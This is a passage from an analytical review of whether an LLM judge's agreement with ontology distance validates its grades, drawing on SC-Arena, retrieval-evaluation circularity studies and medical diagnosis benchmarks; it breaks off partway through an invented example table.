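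If the judge has seen the ontology, a correlation between its grades and ontology distance is evidence that it applied the hierarchy it was given. This is worth checking, because a judge can misread or ignore the hierarchy. SC-Arena's correlation of 0.62 suggests that GPT-4o-mini applied it to a fair extent, but doesn't show that the grades were right.

### The debate about circular evaluation

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have argued about a related problem for several years. They use language models to judge whether a document is relevant to a query, and the search systems they evaluate increasingly use language models to make the same judgment.

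*LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) warned that developers have a strong incentive to build the evaluation tool into their own systems. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) simulated what happens when they do. They scored the 60 best entries to a 2024 retrieval competition with UMBRELA, an LLM relevance judge, which ranked the systems much as human assessors did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.84. Then they used UMBRELA's own grades to reorder each system's results and scored the systems again. Tau fell to 0.63, and to 0.44 among the top 20. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's grades, but 0.68 to 0.72 with human grades.

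Human assessors did judge the reordered results to be better. UMBRELA's grades were therefore useful inside the systems, but using them there meant that UMBRELA could no longer evaluate those systems. An ontology chain could likewise improve a judge's grades while making the ontology useless as a check on them.

However, circularity should have opposite effects on agreement in the two settings. Dietz and colleagues had an independent human reference, and circularity lowered the judge's agreement with it. In SC-Arena, the contamination is between the judge and the reference itself, so it should raise their agreement, which means a high correlation there is not reassuring.

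*TrustMed-RL* also has the retrieval version of the problem. Zhan and colleagues use the same scoring procedure, including its floor, to reward their model in training and to evaluate it. The model's advantage over models that never trained on that reward may come partly from giving answers that suit the procedure.

Replies to the circularity argument have added measurements and a possible defence. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used eight re-rankers, which are models that reorder search results, as judges. The re-rankers agreed with human assessors at least as well as UMBRELA did in about 40% to 50% of comparisons. But they strongly favoured their own rankings, followed by those of models from the same family. So judges that agreed well with people on a general sample of systems were still biased towards systems that worked as they did.

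*DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a method that generates questions and answers for grading reports, points out that circularity can also arise by accident, through a shared model or a similar prompt. It guards against this by grounding the evaluation in documents and using a different model family, and this combination withstood a test designed to expose circularity. Zhao and colleagues also ground their annotation judge in outside material, but that material is the ontology that later serves as the reference. Changing the judge's model family, as they did with DeepSeek, leaves the same chain in the prompt.

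### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Three changes to SC-Arena's experiment would help show how much of the 0.62 depends on the judge's access to the ontology. Each changes only what the judge receives or has already seen, and keeps the tested models' answers the same wherever possible.

| Change | Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the chain | Correlation with distance falls, agreement with experts doesn't | The chain mainly pulled scores towards the reference |
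| | Both fall | The chain gave the judge knowledge it needed |
| | Neither falls | The judge didn't need the chain |
| Replace it with a false chain | Scores follow the false chain | The judge applies whatever hierarchy it receives |
| | Scores stay the same | The judge relies on what it learned in training |
| Use a branch the judge has never seen, with no chain | Correlation holds | Knowledge of the subject is enough |
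| | Correlation falls | The judge relied on memory of the ontology, or knows these cells poorly |

Removing the chain would take little work or compute, since the answers are short and SC-Arena's code is public. The rubric should also be tested in a version that doesn't mention parents, siblings or levels, which could define a 3 as "right about the broad type, wrong or silent about the subtype". Running both rubrics with and without the chain gives four conditions, which would separate the first two routes. Experts should also grade a sample of the answers, because without their grades a fall in the correlation could mean less contamination or a worse judge.

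If deleting the chain from the prompt changes nothing, the judge may be recalling it from memory. Dietz and colleagues describe a similar weakness, which they call "predictable secrets", in evaluations that depend on information hidden from the system. Hiding the information achieves nothing if a language model can guess it, so they suggest asking a model to guess. Here, researchers could ask the judge to write out the chain for each correct cell type. If it can do so almost word for word, deleting the chain removed very little information that the judge didn't already have.

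Researchers could test the "supporting reference" defence directly by giving the judge a false chain. In the natural killer example, they could insert "B cell" between "lymphocyte" and the correct subtype, which would make it an ancestor. If the judge still gave "B cell" a low score, it would be using the chain as support, as intended. If the score rose to 4 or 5, the judge would be taking its grade from the chain.

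An error that crude might be too easy to spot, so a subtler version is worth adding. If researchers insert two invented classes between "natural killer cell" and "mature natural killer cell", the over-general answer moves from two levels above the correct type to four, although the cells haven't changed. A lower score would show that the judge counts levels. In both versions, researchers can check whether the scores correlate more strongly with the true distances or the false ones.

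The unseen branch can use cell types that curators added after the judge's training data ended, and the Cell Ontology's frequent releases supply plenty. But a new entry can describe a cell that has been in the literature for years, and the judge will have read little about a cell that really is new. Bombieri and colleagues' results suggest that this limited exposure alone could reduce performance. The comparison should therefore match new and old cell types for how often they appear in print.

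Biologists could avoid much of this difficulty by arranging well-known cells into a private branch, a hierarchy of their own that they keep unpublished. The judge would have read about the cells but never seen the arrangement. The private branch would have to differ from the public ontology in places where both arrangements are defensible. If the judge's scores followed the public version in those places, the most likely explanation would be that the judge was recalling it.

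## Does a short distance in the hierarchy mean a better answer?

Even if the judge has never seen the ontology and nothing contaminates the comparison, its agreement with ontology distance is useful only if answers closer to the correct concept are better. There is good evidence that neighbouring concepts tend to be similar. It is much less clear that distance can separate acceptable inexact answers from unacceptable ones, and a study of coded diagnoses suggests that it barely can.

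### Neighbouring cell types are alike

The main evidence for the Cell Ontology comes from *Leveraging the Cell Ontology to classify unseen cell types*, by Wang, Pisco and colleagues (2021). They built OnClass, a program that labels cells by type from their gene activity, and first checked whether the ontology reflects how similar cells are. In one check, the written definitions of directly linked cell types had an average text similarity of 0.67, compared with 0.49 for types four links apart.

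Part of this difference probably comes from how curators write definitions. A Cell Ontology definition usually begins with a broader class, as in "a lymphocyte of B lineage", so neighbouring classes share words for that reason alone.

Gene activity is a better check, because it comes from measurements of cells. The correlation between closeness in the ontology and similarity in gene activity was 0.65 for lung cells and 0.93 for pancreas cells. However, the ontology and the gene activity data aren't fully independent, since biologists use gene activity both to define cell types and to label the cells in a dataset.

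Wang and colleagues measured distance by simulating a walker that follows links at random from one cell type and sometimes jumps back to its start. Two cell types are close if walkers starting from them spend time in the same places. This measure depends on all the routes between two types, so the figures of 0.65 and 0.93 may not hold for the shortest-path distance in SC-Arena, which counts only the links on the shortest route.

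OnClass also uses the hierarchy to assign cells to types that were absent from its training data, based on where those types sit relative to the ones it was trained on. In one mouse dataset it correctly labelled 97% of the cells from 8 such types, although the figure fell to 54% for the largest set of unseen types. It did better on types that were close to a known type in the hierarchy. The hierarchy couldn't have helped in this way if it were unrelated to biology.

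### People's ratings of similarity

A second line of evidence compares hierarchies with human judgment. In 1965, Rubenstein and Goodenough asked 51 people to rate 65 pairs of English words from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (same meaning). In 1991, Miller and Charles repeated the exercise with 30 of the pairs and 38 people. The table gives the correlation (Pearson's $r$) between the average ratings and four of the WordNet measures, with the sign of the Jiang-Conrath distance reversed.

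| Measure | 30 pairs | 65 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Leacock-Chodorow (path length) | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Jiang-Conrath | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Lin | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Resnik | 0.77 | 0.78 |

These values are nearly as high as those for individual people. When Resnik asked ten more people to rate the 30 pairs, their individual ratings correlated with the earlier averages at 0.88.

But the pairs range from "car" and "automobile" to "noon" and "string", and such a wide spread makes a high correlation easier to reach. If we keep only the 21 pairs that people rated between 1 and 3, the correlation for path length drops from 0.84 to 0.56. Path length can also be far off for individual pairs. "Serf" and "slave" are six links apart in WordNet, as are "fruit" and "furnace", but people rated the first pair 3.46 and the second 0.05.

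The medical results are weaker. For *Measures of semantic similarity and relatedness in the biomedical domain* (Pedersen et al., 2007), three physicians and nine medical coders (people who translate clinical notes into standard codes) rated 30 pairs of medical concepts on a four-point scale from "unrelated" to "practically synonymous". SNOMED CT contained both concepts in 29 of the pairs.

*Semantic similarity in the biomedical domain* (Garla and Brandt, 2012) lists rank correlations for path length of 0.51 with the coders and 0.36 with the physicians. A measure based on the words that appear near each concept in medical text had correlations of 0.75 with the coders and 0.84 with the physicians.

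Inconsistent raters can't explain the low correlation for physicians. *Indirect association and ranking hypotheses for literature based discovery* reports that the physicians' ratings correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. The mean of three such raters has a reliability of about 0.86, so a measure could correlate with it at up to about 0.93. The small sample is a more serious problem. With 29 pairs, the 95% interval around 0.36 runs from about 0 to 0.64, so the difference between physicians and coders could be chance. If the difference is real, it may be because coders work with hierarchies like SNOMED CT every day.

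Path length also correlates only modestly with human ratings in larger samples. Garla and Brandt also used 566 pairs that medical residents had rated for similarity and 587 they had rated for relatedness. They measured distances in the UMLS, a compendium that merges many medical vocabularies. Path length had a rho of 0.23 with similarity and 0.17 with relatedness when they used only the SNOMED CT portion, and 0.40 and 0.34 when they used the whole compendium.

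Some of the shortfall arises because people judge closeness differently from the way a hierarchy measures it. *Determining similarity of scientific entities in annotation datasets* reprints pairs from the 2007 study, including "delusions" and "schizophrenia". A physician will see an obvious connection, but a delusion isn't a kind of schizophrenia, and the two aren't close in a hierarchy of *is-a* links.

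### Clinicians' verdicts on inexact codes

These raters judged how similar two concepts were, whereas a grader has to decide whether one concept is acceptable in place of the other. Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues (2025) came much closer to that question in *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*.

Two rheumatologists and a commercial program separately matched diagnoses from hospital letters to SNOMED CT codes. A panel of clinicians then agreed on the correct codes for 102 of the diagnoses and rated the submitted codes as good, acceptable or not acceptable. Del-Pinto and colleagues compared these ratings with path length, averaging the distances where a diagnosis needed several codes. The table shows how the codes with each rating fall into distance bands.

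| Panel's rating | Exact match | Up to 1 link away | Over 1, up to 2 | Over 2, up to 3 | Over 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 86% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 4% |
| Acceptable | 0% | 43% | 17% | 9% | 31% |
| Not acceptable | 0% | 20% | 33% | 7% | 40% |

Across the whole table, distance is a good proxy for the panel's ratings, as they conclude, but nearly all of the association comes from the exact matches. Excluding those matches, about 71% of good codes, 69% of acceptable ones and 60% of unacceptable ones are within 3 links.

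We can roughly estimate the rank correlation between distance and rating from the published percentages if we assume that the two clinicians and the program each supplied about a third of the codes. The correlation is about 0.7 for all codes and about 0.1 for the inexact ones. If we draw one acceptable and one unacceptable code at random from the inexact ones, the acceptable code is closer 46% of the time, the unacceptable code is closer 27% of the time, and both fall in the same distance band the rest of the time.

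A program can recognise exact matches once the answers have identifiers, so a language model judge is needed only for inexact answers. A check on the judge therefore has to work for those answers, but in this study distance was almost unrelated to the clinicians' verdicts on them.

These numbers are limited evidence. The percentages for unacceptable codes are consistent with a total of only 15 cases, and the two rheumatologists also sat on the panel that rated their codes. The coders were competent, so most of their errors were small. SC-Arena's models made many gross errors, and distance should be better at separating those from near misses.

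The individual cases show why distance failed here. For "mild colitis", one clinician chose "Disorder of colon", a single link from the correct code. The panel rejected it as too broad because it leaves out the inflammation. For "left side perineal tenosynovitis" (an inflamed tendon sheath), the panel accepted "Tenosynovitis", which is also broader than the diagnosis but still names the disease.

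### Pairs that the hierarchy misplaces

One problem with path length is that some links represent larger differences in meaning than others. Wang and colleagues found that the definitions of sibling cell types become more alike deeper in the hierarchy. Confusing two siblings near the bottom is therefore usually a smaller mistake than confusing two near the top, even though the path length is 2 in both cases.

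Garla and Brandt give the example of lovastatin, which is both a statin and an enzyme inhibitor. A doctor who reads "statin" knows that the drug lowers cholesterol, but "enzyme inhibitor" also covers drugs for pain, infections and high blood pressure. If an ontology links lovastatin directly to both classes, both answers are one link away.

Measures that weight links by how specific the concepts are do somewhat better. On the 566 pairs rated for similarity, with the SNOMED CT portion of the UMLS, the best such measure raised rho from 0.23 to 0.36, which is still low. It estimated specificity from the hierarchy itself, by comparing the number of end points below a concept with the number of its ancestors.

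Curators also cover some areas in more detail than others. The disease classification ICD-10 has a code for "other specified congenital malformation syndromes, not elsewhere classified". In *Ontology- and LLM-based data harmonization for federated learning in healthcare*, Kokash, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced this code to 329 terms in Mondo and the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a vocabulary of abnormal traits. Of the codes they could trace, 98% led to ten or fewer terms.

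Alport syndrome, an inherited kidney disease, and Zellweger syndrome, which usually kills in infancy, share a single ICD-10 code. If a model confused them, its answer would be at distance 0 from the correct one in ICD-10. In an ontology with a separate term for each syndrome, the same mistake would have a distance above 0.

Some concepts are far apart in the hierarchy although they mean nearly the same thing. Garla and Brandt point out that SNOMED CT has two concepts called "glomus tumor", one for the disorder and one for the abnormal tissue. A model could give the right name and still receive a large distance if the grounding step mapped that name to the wrong concept.

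*CUILESS2016*, a collection of clinical notes with SNOMED CT codes, describes the same difficulty with duplicate meanings. When two annotators chose different codes, they used their medical knowledge to decide whether the codes were equivalent, without relying on the ontology's structure. They reached a consensus on every case but one. The annotators agreed 71.6% of the time when equivalent codes were counted as agreement.

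A hierarchy may also classify concepts by a principle that doesn't suit the task. SNOMED CT separates procedures from disorders, which is sensible for record-keeping but means that "mechanical ventilation" and "respiratory failure requiring assisted ventilation" share an ancestor only near the root. The physician in the study by Kokash and colleagues still accepted them as a match, because a record of the treatment implied respiratory failure.

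Allowing more kinds of relation can fix some distances but make others misleading. "Heart" and "myocardium" (the heart muscle), another of the 2007 pairs, are close if the path may follow *part-of* links. But the *IHI2012 semantic similarity tutorial* warns that a path that mixes relations "can lead to big semantic jumps". In WordNet, an automobile has a suspension, a suspension has shock absorbers, and "cushion" is another word for a shock absorber, so "automobile" and "cushion" are two links apart. People rated that pair 0.97 out of 4.

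Garla and Brandt tested the idea with a random-walk measure on the whole UMLS. Its rho with the 566 similarity ratings fell from 0.41 to 0.25 when they used every available relation type instead of only *is-a*.

The most worrying errors are close to the correct answer in the hierarchy but have serious consequences. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes are 2 links apart in a hierarchy that lists them side by side under diabetes mellitus. People with type 1 need insulin to survive, while many people with type 2 start with tablets and changes in diet. If a doctor treats type 1 as type 2 and withholds insulin, the patient can die. The vague answer "diabetes mellitus" would prompt further tests, but it is only one link closer to type 1 than "type 2 diabetes" is. If the hierarchy had one more level between diabetes mellitus and the two types, the vague answer and the dangerous one would tie, as "natural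 killer cell" and the wrong subtype do.

Kokash and colleagues found similar pairs in records of pregnancies and births. The language model in their study wrongly accepted congenital laryngomalacia (a soft larynx from birth) as a match for the acquired form, and a brain haemorrhage above grade 2 as a match for one of grade 2.

This kind of mistake raises a judge's correlation with ontology distance, because the distance between such pairs is also short.

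Finally, revisions to a hierarchy move concepts and so change the distances between them. The 2007 study used a 2004 version of SNOMED CT. Garla and Brandt measured path length for the same pairs in the July 2011 release, and its correlation with the ratings (rho) rose from 0.51 to 0.66 for the coders and from 0.36 to 0.50 for the physicians. Both analyses used the same ratings, though differences in software may account for part of the rise. The distance from "B cell" to the correct natural killer subtype also changes between versions of the hierarchy, although "B cell" is equally wrong in all of them.

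### The task decides which neighbours are acceptable

Clearer links and more even branches would fix some of these problems, but whether a parent or a child of the correct concept is a good answer would still depend on what someone wants to use the answer for.

Kokash and colleagues worked on data harmonisation, which means converting records from different hospitals into shared terms. Their first dataset had 512 free-text records of drug exposure in pregnancy and its outcomes. For each outcome, a program retrieved up to three similar terms from Mondo and HPO, which produced 1,401 pairs of a record and a candidate term. GPT-4o and a physician then independently accepted or rejected each pair.

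| | Physician accepted | Physician rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Model accepted** | agreement | 98 pairs |
| **Model rejected** | 18 pairs | agreement |

The two agreed on 1,285 pairs, or 92%. Of the 98 pairs that only the model accepted, the candidate named a different disease in just 27, and in 57 it was a valid term but narrower than the record.

Those 57 were mistakes by the study's own rule. The prompt asked the model to accept a term that was the same or broader and to reject a narrower one. A broader term loses detail but stays true. Converting a record that says only "respiratory" to "respiratory infections", however, adds a fact that nobody wrote down, and that fact would carry into every later analysis.

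The 57 acceptances could be right for a different task. A researcher who wants to find possible infections and then read each record by hand would rather see too many than too few. Del-Pinto and colleagues make the same point about their own ratings, noting that a search for one subtype of rheumatoid arthritis needs exact codes, while a study of anyone with arthritis can use much looser ones.

Path length is the same in both directions, so it can't represent either rule. Reversing the rule would reverse the correct grades but wouldn't change any distance.

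Expert ratings also depend on the task. The physician had accepted 18 matches that the model rejected. After the researchers explained their rule to him, he withdrew his acceptance of 11 of them. He had thought these 11 were good enough for the study, although they broke the rule.

He stood by some others, including "adverse drug reaction" for "adverse event". The first term is generally narrower, but all of these records concerned the effects of drugs, so he assumed that a drug was the cause. The study relied on this one physician, and another might have judged differently.

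An LLM judge needs a similar instruction. SC-Arena required models to name a cell type as specifically as the label does, but its rubric could be read as giving "natural killer cell" any score from 3 to 5. Until someone decides how many points an answer should lose for a missing detail, there is no correct way to rank the over-general answer against the wrong sibling, and ontology distance can't determine one.

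### Why two good correlations don't guarantee a third

Even if the judge's scores correlate with distance, and distance correlates with correctness, the scores may not correlate with correctness. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, note that two positive correlations don't ensure that the third is positive.

In an invented example, the correct answer is "naive regulatory T cell". It has two parts, the cell's function (regulatory) and its stage (naive, meaning it hasn't met its target yet). Suppose each wrong part adds 2 links to the distance, the judge rewards only the function, and the laboratory using the answers cares only about the stage.

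| Answer | Distance | Judge's score | Useful to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, regulatory | 0 | 5 | yes |
| Memory, regulatory | 2 | 5 | no |
| Naive, not regulatory | 2 | 1 | yes |
| Memory, not regulatory | 4 | 1 | no |

The judge's scores and the answers' usefulness both correlate with closeness in the hierarchy (rho = 0.71 for each), but they don't correlate with each other (rho = 0). This is because closeness reflects both parts of the answer, while the judge's scores depend on one part and usefulness to the laboratory depends on the other.

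*When is correlation transitive* proves how far apart things can get. As in the discussion of contamination, let $s$ be the judge's score, $d$ the closeness in the ontology and $q$ the true quality of the answer. Then

$$r_{sd}\,r_{dq} - \sqrt{(1-r_{sd}^2)(1-r_{dq}^2)} \;\le\; r_{sq} \;\le\; r_{sd}\,r_{dq} + \sqrt{(1-r_{sd}^2)(1-r_{dq}^2)}$$

The proof splits both score and quality into a part that follows closeness and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The parts that follow closeness contribute $r_{sd}\,r_{dq}$ to the correlation between score and quality. The remainders contribute the square root multiplied by the correlation between the remainders, which can be anything from -1 to 1. Those two extremes give the two limits.

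The result holds for Pearson's $r$. It also holds for Spearman's rho, as long as all three correlations use the same answers. When scores have many ties, the exact limits may not be attainable.

In SC-Arena, $r_{sd}$ is 0.6212. Nobody has measured $r_{dq}$ there, so the table tries several values.

| Closeness and quality ($r_{dq}$) | Lowest possible $r_{sq}$ | Highest possible $r_{sq}$ |
|---|---|---|
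| 0.1 | -0.72 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | -0.37 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | -0.12 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

With a generous value of 0.8, the correlation between the judge's scores and correctness could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.97. With 0.7, the rough estimate for all the codes Del-Pinto's panel rated, the correlation could be negative.

A positive correlation is certain only if the squares of the two known correlations add up to more than 1. R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* derives the same condition. For 0.6212 and 0.8, the sum is 1.03, barely above 1, and it would drop below 1 if $r_{dq}$ were less than 0.78. To guarantee a correlation of at least 0.5 between the judge's scores and correctness, $r_{dq}$ would have to be about 0.99.

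The requirement is so strict because a correlation is the cosine of an angle, and the angles can add up. A correlation of 0.6212 corresponds to 51.6 degrees and one of 0.8 to 36.9 degrees. In the worst case they add up to 88.5 degrees, just short of the 90 degrees at which the correlation is zero.

The limits are worst cases, and a researcher may want a best guess instead. *When is correlation transitive* shows that, if nothing else is known about the three quantities, the third correlation can be expected, on average, to be the product of the other two, here 0.50. The value of 0.78 in the earlier discussion of contamination came from the same two correlations, but on the assumption that scores follow closeness only because both follow quality. The assumption behind 0.50 is that scores follow quality only to the extent that both follow closeness. The SC-Arena data fit either assumption.

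The lowest value, 0.03, would require a very strange judge that almost always gave higher scores to the worse answers among those at the same distance. If the correlation between the remainders is modest, say from -0.3 to 0.3, then $r_{sq}$ lies between 0.36 and 0.64. Where it falls in that range depends on how the judge scores answers that the ontology places equally far away, such as "natural killer cell" and the wrong subtype, and the figure of 0.6212 doesn't measure that.

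## If the ontology is trusted, why not grade with it directly?

A researcher who correlates a judge's scores with ontology distance already has a distance for every answer in the test. If shorter distances mean better answers, those distances could serve as the grades, and the judge would be unnecessary. If the judge is supposed to grade better than the distance does, the correlation can't show that it does, because the judge could be right or wrong wherever the two disagree.

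Several medical benchmarks grade directly with an ontology or a disease classification. Each needs a rule that turns positions in the hierarchy into credit and still has to match free text to identifiers.

### Full credit for a broader diagnosis

Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, tested seven language models on 5,213 published cases of rare genetic disease. For each case, the model received a list of the patient's features and returned a ranked list of diagnoses. They compared the models with Exomiser, an established program that ranks diseases by how well their known features match the patient's.

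The researchers wanted to avoid human grading because it seemed inconsistent. They found 36 earlier studies of language models on diagnostic cases, 34 of which had people compare the answers with the correct diagnosis. Reported accuracy varied widely, even between studies that used the same cases. In one of these studies, from 2023, two scorers agreed on only 66% of scores for 80 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

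Reese and colleagues therefore match every diagnosis to a term in Mondo and apply a fixed rule. An answer counts as correct if it has the same identifier as the true diagnosis or an equivalent one, or if the true diagnosis is a "close descendant" of the answer. So "geleophysic dysplasia" earns full credit when the patient has geleophysic dysplasia 2. The models had no genetic data, which they would have needed to tell the subtypes apart.

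Unlike path length, this rule depends on direction. On the natural killer cell question, it would accept "natural killer cell" and reject the wrong sibling. But the paper also describes all genetic forms of a disease as equivalent for ranking, which would make a wrong subtype correct too, so even a fixed rule has to be stated exactly.

The best language model, o1-preview, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 23.6% of cases, compared with 35.5% for Exomiser. The main results all include credit for broader terms, so they don't show how much that credit changed the percentages.

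This ranking no longer holds for newer models. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) reports results for RareSeek-R1, a language model trained on rare diseases, on 5,213 cases from the same collection. With access to a database of diseases, genes and symptoms, RareSeek-R1 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 41.4% of cases, compared with 27.0% for Exomiser. Neither tool had the patients' genetic data.

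Exomiser's result is 8.5 percentage points lower here than in the first study. A stricter matching rule could explain the drop, but so could a different version of the program or different settings. Direct grades are comparable only between studies that use the same matching rule and software.

### Partial credit for shared ancestors

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025) give partial credit in *H-DDx*. They tested 22 language models on 730 synthetic patients. Each model listed five possible diagnoses, and the reference for each patient was also a list, called a differential diagnosis. The researchers matched both lists to ICD-10, which they treated as a four-level tree, from broad chapters down to subcategories.

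They then add every ancestor of every diagnosis to the list it came from. Let $R_i$ be the expanded reference list for patient $i$ and $M_i$ the model's expanded list. Each patient then has two figures:

$$p_i = \frac{|M_i \cap R_i|}{|M_i|}, \qquad r_i = \frac{|M_i \cap R_i|}{|R_i|}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the model's expanded list that is also in the reference, and $r_i$ is the share of the reference that the model found. The averages over all patients, $\bar{p}$ and $\bar{r}$, give the final score, which runs from 0 to 1:

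$$HDF1 = \frac{2\,\bar{p}\,\bar{r}}{\bar{p} + \bar{r}}$$

For a single patient with one predicted and one correct diagnosis, HDF1 equals the Wu-Palmer similarity, so it also ranks the wrong natural killer subtype above the true but incomplete answer.

The new score changed the ranking of models considerably. MediPhi, a small model with medical training, ranked 20th by top-5 accuracy but second by HDF1. Top-5 accuracy measures how often the final diagnosis is among the model's five diagnoses. However, only 0.004 separated second place from fifth by HDF1.

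One patient's case shows where such a change can come from. The final diagnosis is bronchiectasis (damaged, widened airways), and the reference list also contains bronchitis, lung cancer, tuberculosis and acute pulmonary oedema. GPT-4o lists bronchiectasis and MediPhi doesn't, but GPT-4o scores 0.21 and MediPhi scores 0.57.

The published codes are enough to reconstruct both scores. With ancestors included, the reference list has 13 entries. GPT-4o's list has 16 entries and shares 3 with the reference, which gives $2 \times 3/(13+16) = 0.21$. MediPhi's list has 15 and shares 8, which gives $2 \times 8/(13+15) = 0.57$.

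Lim and colleagues explain MediPhi's score by noting that pneumonia and bronchitis are in the same ICD-10 chapter as bronchiectasis. But bronchitis is itself on the reference list, and pneumonia adds no shared entry beyond those bronchitis supplies. Most of MediPhi's advantage comes from naming three of the five listed diseases, while GPT-4o named one. Counting those matches without using a hierarchy would give 0.6 and 0.2, which is almost the same result.

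Switching from top-5 accuracy to HDF1 changes two things at once, because HDF1 compares whole lists and also gives credit for near misses. Scoring all 22 models on whole lists without ancestors would show how much the hierarchy contributes. Whether MediPhi's list is better depends on its use, since a doctor who tested only for the diseases on it would miss the one the patient has.

### Fixed categories and diagnostic distance

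*Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) uses a simpler rule. A model lists the diagnoses of 1,268 invented patients, each with several hospital or clinic visits, and a diagnosis counts as correct if the first three characters of its ICD-10 code match those of the reference code. Missing a life-threatening condition lowers the score more than missing a routine one. The best model scored 0.73 out of 1. Seven physicians averaged 0.66 on a subset of 13 patients, with individual scores from 0.21 to 0.89.

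Comparing only the first three characters of two codes can hide an important difference. One example patient has a hyperosmolar crisis, a dangerous complication of diabetes with the code E11.01. Ordinary type 2 diabetes is E11.9. Because both codes begin with E11, the rule as stated would give a model credit for recognising the emergency even if it listed only the patient's long-standing diabetes.

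*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "semantic diagnostic distance" for conversations in which a model questions a simulated patient. A less specific code for the right kind of heart attack counts as a minor error, and a code from another ICD-10 chapter counts as a severe one. A diagnosis that matches one of the patient's secondary conditions counts as clinically consistent instead of wrong. The paper doesn't yet give a complete formula and leaves testing models to future work, so the distance hasn't changed any results.

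Chouayfati and colleagues' main example is a patient with giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness if untreated. The model diagnoses a tension headache. The two codes are far apart because ICD-10 lists the arteritis with musculoskeletal diseases and the headache with diseases of the nervous system, which has nothing to do with the risk of blindness. The researchers use a separate harm index to assess that risk, and it classes the mistake as a delay of care.

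### From free text to an identifier

All these rules need identifiers, so a mistake in grounding causes a mistake in grading. Grounding usually starts with a search for candidate terms. Reese and colleagues first look for an exact match with a Mondo name or synonym, then take the most similar term if its similarity is above a threshold.

When Chouayfati and colleagues searched the UMLS for exact matches, they missed too many concepts, and looser searches ranked terms highly for superficial overlap in wording. They also asked MedGemma, a medical language model, for the concepts' identifiers directly, and it invented some.

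Zhang and Ji (2026) had a similar problem with the Cell Ontology in *LLM-based cell type annotation harmonization across single-cell studies using GCTHarmony*. They told GPT-4o to return only the exact name of an ontology term, but in 74% of their test sets, fewer than 90% of its answers were real terms. Each test set covered one tissue from one dataset.

Their own method, GCTHarmony, converts the cell name and every candidate term into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and picks the closest term. Abbreviations such as "AT1" caused errors, so the default version first has GPT-4o write a one-sentence description of the cell. This lowered the average share of completely wrong matches from 2% to 1%.

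A language model then chooses among the candidate codes. Lim and colleagues tested this step on 101 diagnoses that clinicians had coded by hand. The correct ICD-10 code was among the top 15 candidates 99% of the time but ranked first only 71.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 93.1% when GPT-4o chose from the 15, and to 86.1% when GPT-4o-mini did. H-DDx therefore still depends on a language model's judgment, but only to match a name to a code, not to decide how good the answer is.

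Lim and colleagues argue that the remaining errors do little harm because all of them were correct one level up in ICD-10, but their list of errors includes counterexamples. The pipeline matched "transient fatigue" to "heat fatigue, transient", which is in a different chapter, and matched drug-induced acute kidney injury to a different category of kidney disease.

Compound answers are harder because one identifier may not cover them. In one journal case, the correct diagnosis was a *Staphylococcus aureus* bloodstream infection together with an infected vascular graft. An answer can name the right site and leave out the bacterium, or the reverse. Hedged answers such as "natural killer cell or CD8 T cell" have the same problem.

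*Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) keeps several identifiers for ambiguous diagnoses. This helps keep correct answers from being marked wrong, but each extra identifier is another chance to match the reference by luck. In the same study, each model maps its own diagnoses to UMLS concepts without seeing the reference identifiers, so a model that makes good diagnoses but maps them to the wrong concepts would lose points.

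Finally, the researchers have to decide what to do when no term fits an answer. Reese's team leaves the answer without a term if no candidate passes the threshold. H-DDx and GCTHarmony always choose a term, so even an invented disease or cell type receives a valid identifier.

The published success rates measure different things:

| Source | What the researchers matched | Rate | Meaning of the rate |
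|---|---|---|---|
| Reese and colleagues | models' diagnoses to Mondo | 94.0% | received a term |
| Lim and colleagues | diagnoses to ICD-10 | 93.1% | received the correct code |
| *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* | final diagnoses to the UMLS | 98.0% | received an identifier |
| Park and colleagues | diagnoses to SNOMED CT | 88.0% | received an identifier |
| Park and colleagues | clinical findings to SNOMED CT | 97.5% | received an identifier |
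| Park and colleagues | laboratory findings to LOINC | 28.9% | received an identifier |

Only the 93.1% figure measures accuracy. The other figures measure coverage, which can be high even if many matches are wrong. For ICD-10, for example, Park and colleagues asked a language model to suggest a code for each diagnosis it extracted. For 83.2% of the diagnoses, they accepted the code at the first step because it was in the official table. This confirms only that the code exists, not that it belongs to that diagnosis. Another 7.3% kept a code that had failed every check, with a warning flag, and 5.0% ended up with no code.

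The 28.9% has a fairly harmless explanation. LOINC is a coding system for laboratory tests and other observations, whereas most of the unmatched findings are conclusions drawn from several results, such as "anion-gap metabolic acidosis", a build-up of acid in the blood. SNOMED CT has terms for these, so they still have identifiers. Coverage depends on both the quality of the search and whether the chosen resource was built for this kind of answer.

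### Answers that drop out of the correlation

Trusting an LLM judge because its scores correlate with ontology distance assumes that the judge is as reliable on untested answers as on tested ones. Researchers can compute the correlation only for answers that map to the ontology, and a program could grade those directly. The judge is most needed for answers that don't map to the ontology, and the correlation doesn't measure how well it grades them.

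The following example is invented. Eight models answer the natural killer cell question, and the grounding program can't place three of the answers. A biologist later reads those three and gives each a distance that seems fair. Judges C and D score all eight.

| Answer | Maps? | Distance | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "CD16-positive, CD56-dim natural killer cell" | yes | 0 | 5 | 5 |
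| "Mature natural killer cell" | yes | 1 | 4 | 4 |
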